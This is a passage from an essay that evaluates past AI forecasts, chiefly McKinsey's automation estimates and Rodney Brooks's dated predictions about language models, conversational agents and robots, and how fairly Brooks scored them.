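The institute used these dates to estimate how much work machines could do. In 2017 it estimated that existing technology could automate about half of working time, and in 2023 it raised that to 60–70%. The estimate rose mostly because machines had become better at language, which is necessary for activities that take up a quarter of working time. The increase was less than that quarter, probably because many of those activities also need other abilities that machines still lacked, or because machines could already do some of them.

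Unlike Hinton and Ng, McKinsey treated adoption as a separate question. Its model allows time for companies to turn a capability into a working product, for the product to become cheaper than wages, and for its use to spread. In 2017 McKinsey projected that machines would take over half of the world's work activities between 2035 and 2070, with a midpoint around 2053. Its 2023 update gives 2030 to 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. McKinsey calls this an acceleration of roughly a decade, though the midpoint moved by eight years, while the late date for language understanding moved by thirty. On this model, even a huge, unexpected advance in what machines can do only moderately changes when people stop doing the work.

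These percentages are all estimates. In November 2025, Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported a new estimate from the institute that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of working hours in the United States. The 2023 estimate was higher, at 60–70%, but it covered the whole world, so the two can't be compared directly. The technology improved a great deal in between, so the fall must come from differences in the work covered or in the method.

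### No earlier than

Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, thought most predictions about AI were far too optimistic and that the people making them took no responsibility for being wrong. On 1 January 2018 he published his own list, *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), and promised to review it every New Year's Day until 2050, when he would be 95. He has kept the original wording and dates unchanged, which makes his list one of the easiest from the period to check.

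Most items have a date marked NET, for "no earlier than", or BY. A few have both, and some say NIML, "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. If an event happens at time T, then

NET d is right if T ≥ d, and BY d is right if T ≤ d

If an event never happens, every forecast that it will happen by a certain date (BY) is wrong, and every forecast that it will not happen before a certain date (NET) is right. Brooks's NET forecasts could therefore be wrong only if he was too pessimistic, and Gates's ten-year forecast only if he was too optimistic. Only a forecast that gives both dates can be wrong in either direction.

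Three items concern language. The verdicts are from Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*.

| Forecast | Date | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| General agreement on the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right: large language models, in 2023 |
| Press and researchers stop treating the Turing test and Asimov's laws of robotics as valid measures of progress | NET 2022 | Right |
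| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns | Lab demonstration NET 2023, deployed systems 2025 | "I was too optimistic" |

An outside scorer could dispute all three.

The "next big thing" was supposed to come after deep learning, but language models are deep learning. Brooks writes in 2026 that they use the same kind of networks, with many more layers. Yann LeCun, who was then running Facebook's AI research, had raised this problem in a comment on the original list, saying that deep learning as a general idea was "simply not going away". Brooks replied that he meant only that the excitement would move to a new "poster child". He was right by that definition, which he gave in 2018, before the outcome was known. He also predicted correctly that the crucial paper had already appeared. *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the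 design behind today's language models, came out in June 2017. He was nearly wrong about the timing, because ChatGPT was already famous in December 2022. Brooks argues that it became the big thing only in 2023, and admits that he was lucky with the date.

His verdict on the Turing test relies on its absence from press coverage of ChatGPT. Some researchers were still publishing Turing tests in 2025 and 2026. "Generally" allows exceptions, so his verdict is defensible, but someone else could reasonably say that the prediction hasn't come true.

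Of the three predictions, only the conversational agent describes an ability. Brooks expected it to spread quickly once it worked, because millions of people already had a smart speaker. At the start of 2024 he judged that half of the prediction had come true. People could talk to ChatGPT aloud, and it didn't fall into recognisable patterns, but it remembered only the current conversation. Brooks (2025) kept that verdict. A year later he decided he had been too optimistic, and that language models would need a separate memory of past events and probably continual updating.

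An outsider might reverse both halves of Brooks's judgment. By 2025 ChatGPT could save facts about a user and refer back to earlier conversations. The forecast asked only for an agent that "carries long term context", and people who returned to a project after a month would say ChatGPT did, even though its memory isn't like a person's. Whether such agents avoid recognizable patterns is less certain than Brooks thought. When GPT-4.5 wasn't given a persona, it usually failed to pass for a person in the Turing test, evidently because of something about the way it talked.

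Brooks also judges himself more harshly here than his notation requires. If no such agent existed by 2026, none had appeared before 2023, and his NET date for a demonstration was right. He was wrong to believe that the agent would appear soon after that date. The date for deployed systems is marked neither NET nor BY, and he seems to have read it as the year he expected them.

Brooks's rules give him more leeway elsewhere. In 2025 he added a verdict called "hemming and hawing" for events that resemble something he said would take longer but differ from what people had promised. His main example is driverless taxis that get help from remote staff. The distinction is fair for taxis, because a company that still pays people to watch its cars hasn't removed the cost of drivers. But it is also tempting to use the verdict to excuse a failed forecast. In 2018 Brooks warned that people would wrongly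 claim his predictions had failed, and a forecaster who expects such claims is likely to see them.

Hiltzik (2024), in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, judged that Brooks's predictions had "held up very well". Most of them are about cars, robots and spaceflight. None cover naming objects in photographs, transcribing speech, translating or passing exams, the abilities that improved fastest after 2018. Brooks admits that he had no idea language models were coming, and in his 2025 review he calls their skill with language amazing. Because he made few predictions about machine perception or language, his good record is weak evidence of how well he would have forecast them.

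His list also contains a broad claim as hard to test as Zuckerberg's. He wrote that AI was "less than 1% of the way" to human-level intelligence and physical ability, and immediately added that he had made the number up.

### Errors in both directions

Whether these forecasts were too early or too late depended more on the subject than on whether the forecaster was an optimist or a sceptic. Zuckerberg, the optimist, and McKinsey made their forecasts for language within nine months of each other. Zuckerberg's range was 2021 to 2026, and McKinsey's was 2027 to 2055. Machines probably reached the level of a typical worker between 2023 and 2025, within Zuckerberg's range, although he had said only that this was possible.

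Gates expected robots to be moving patients by January 2025. Brooks wrote in 2018 that a robot able to give elderly people several kinds of physical help would come no earlier than 2028. By the summer of 2026 he had marked this forecast right, eighteen months early, because he was sure no such robot would arrive before 2028. He added that he had been far too optimistic about how soon anyone would pay for the necessary research, so although he was a sceptic, he too had expected robots to progress faster than they did.

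Brooks's rule of thumb partly explains this. He expects a technology soon if versions of it are already in wide use, later if there are only prototypes, and much later if nobody has shown it in a laboratory. The rule worked for robots that lift people, which nobody had demonstrated convincingly. It would also have worked for image recognition and transcription, which were already in people's phones by 2018. It misled him about conversational agents because smart speakers were already in people's homes, but the memory the agents needed had not been invented. The rule also did not indicate that language models would go from a research paper to more than a hundred million users in under six years.
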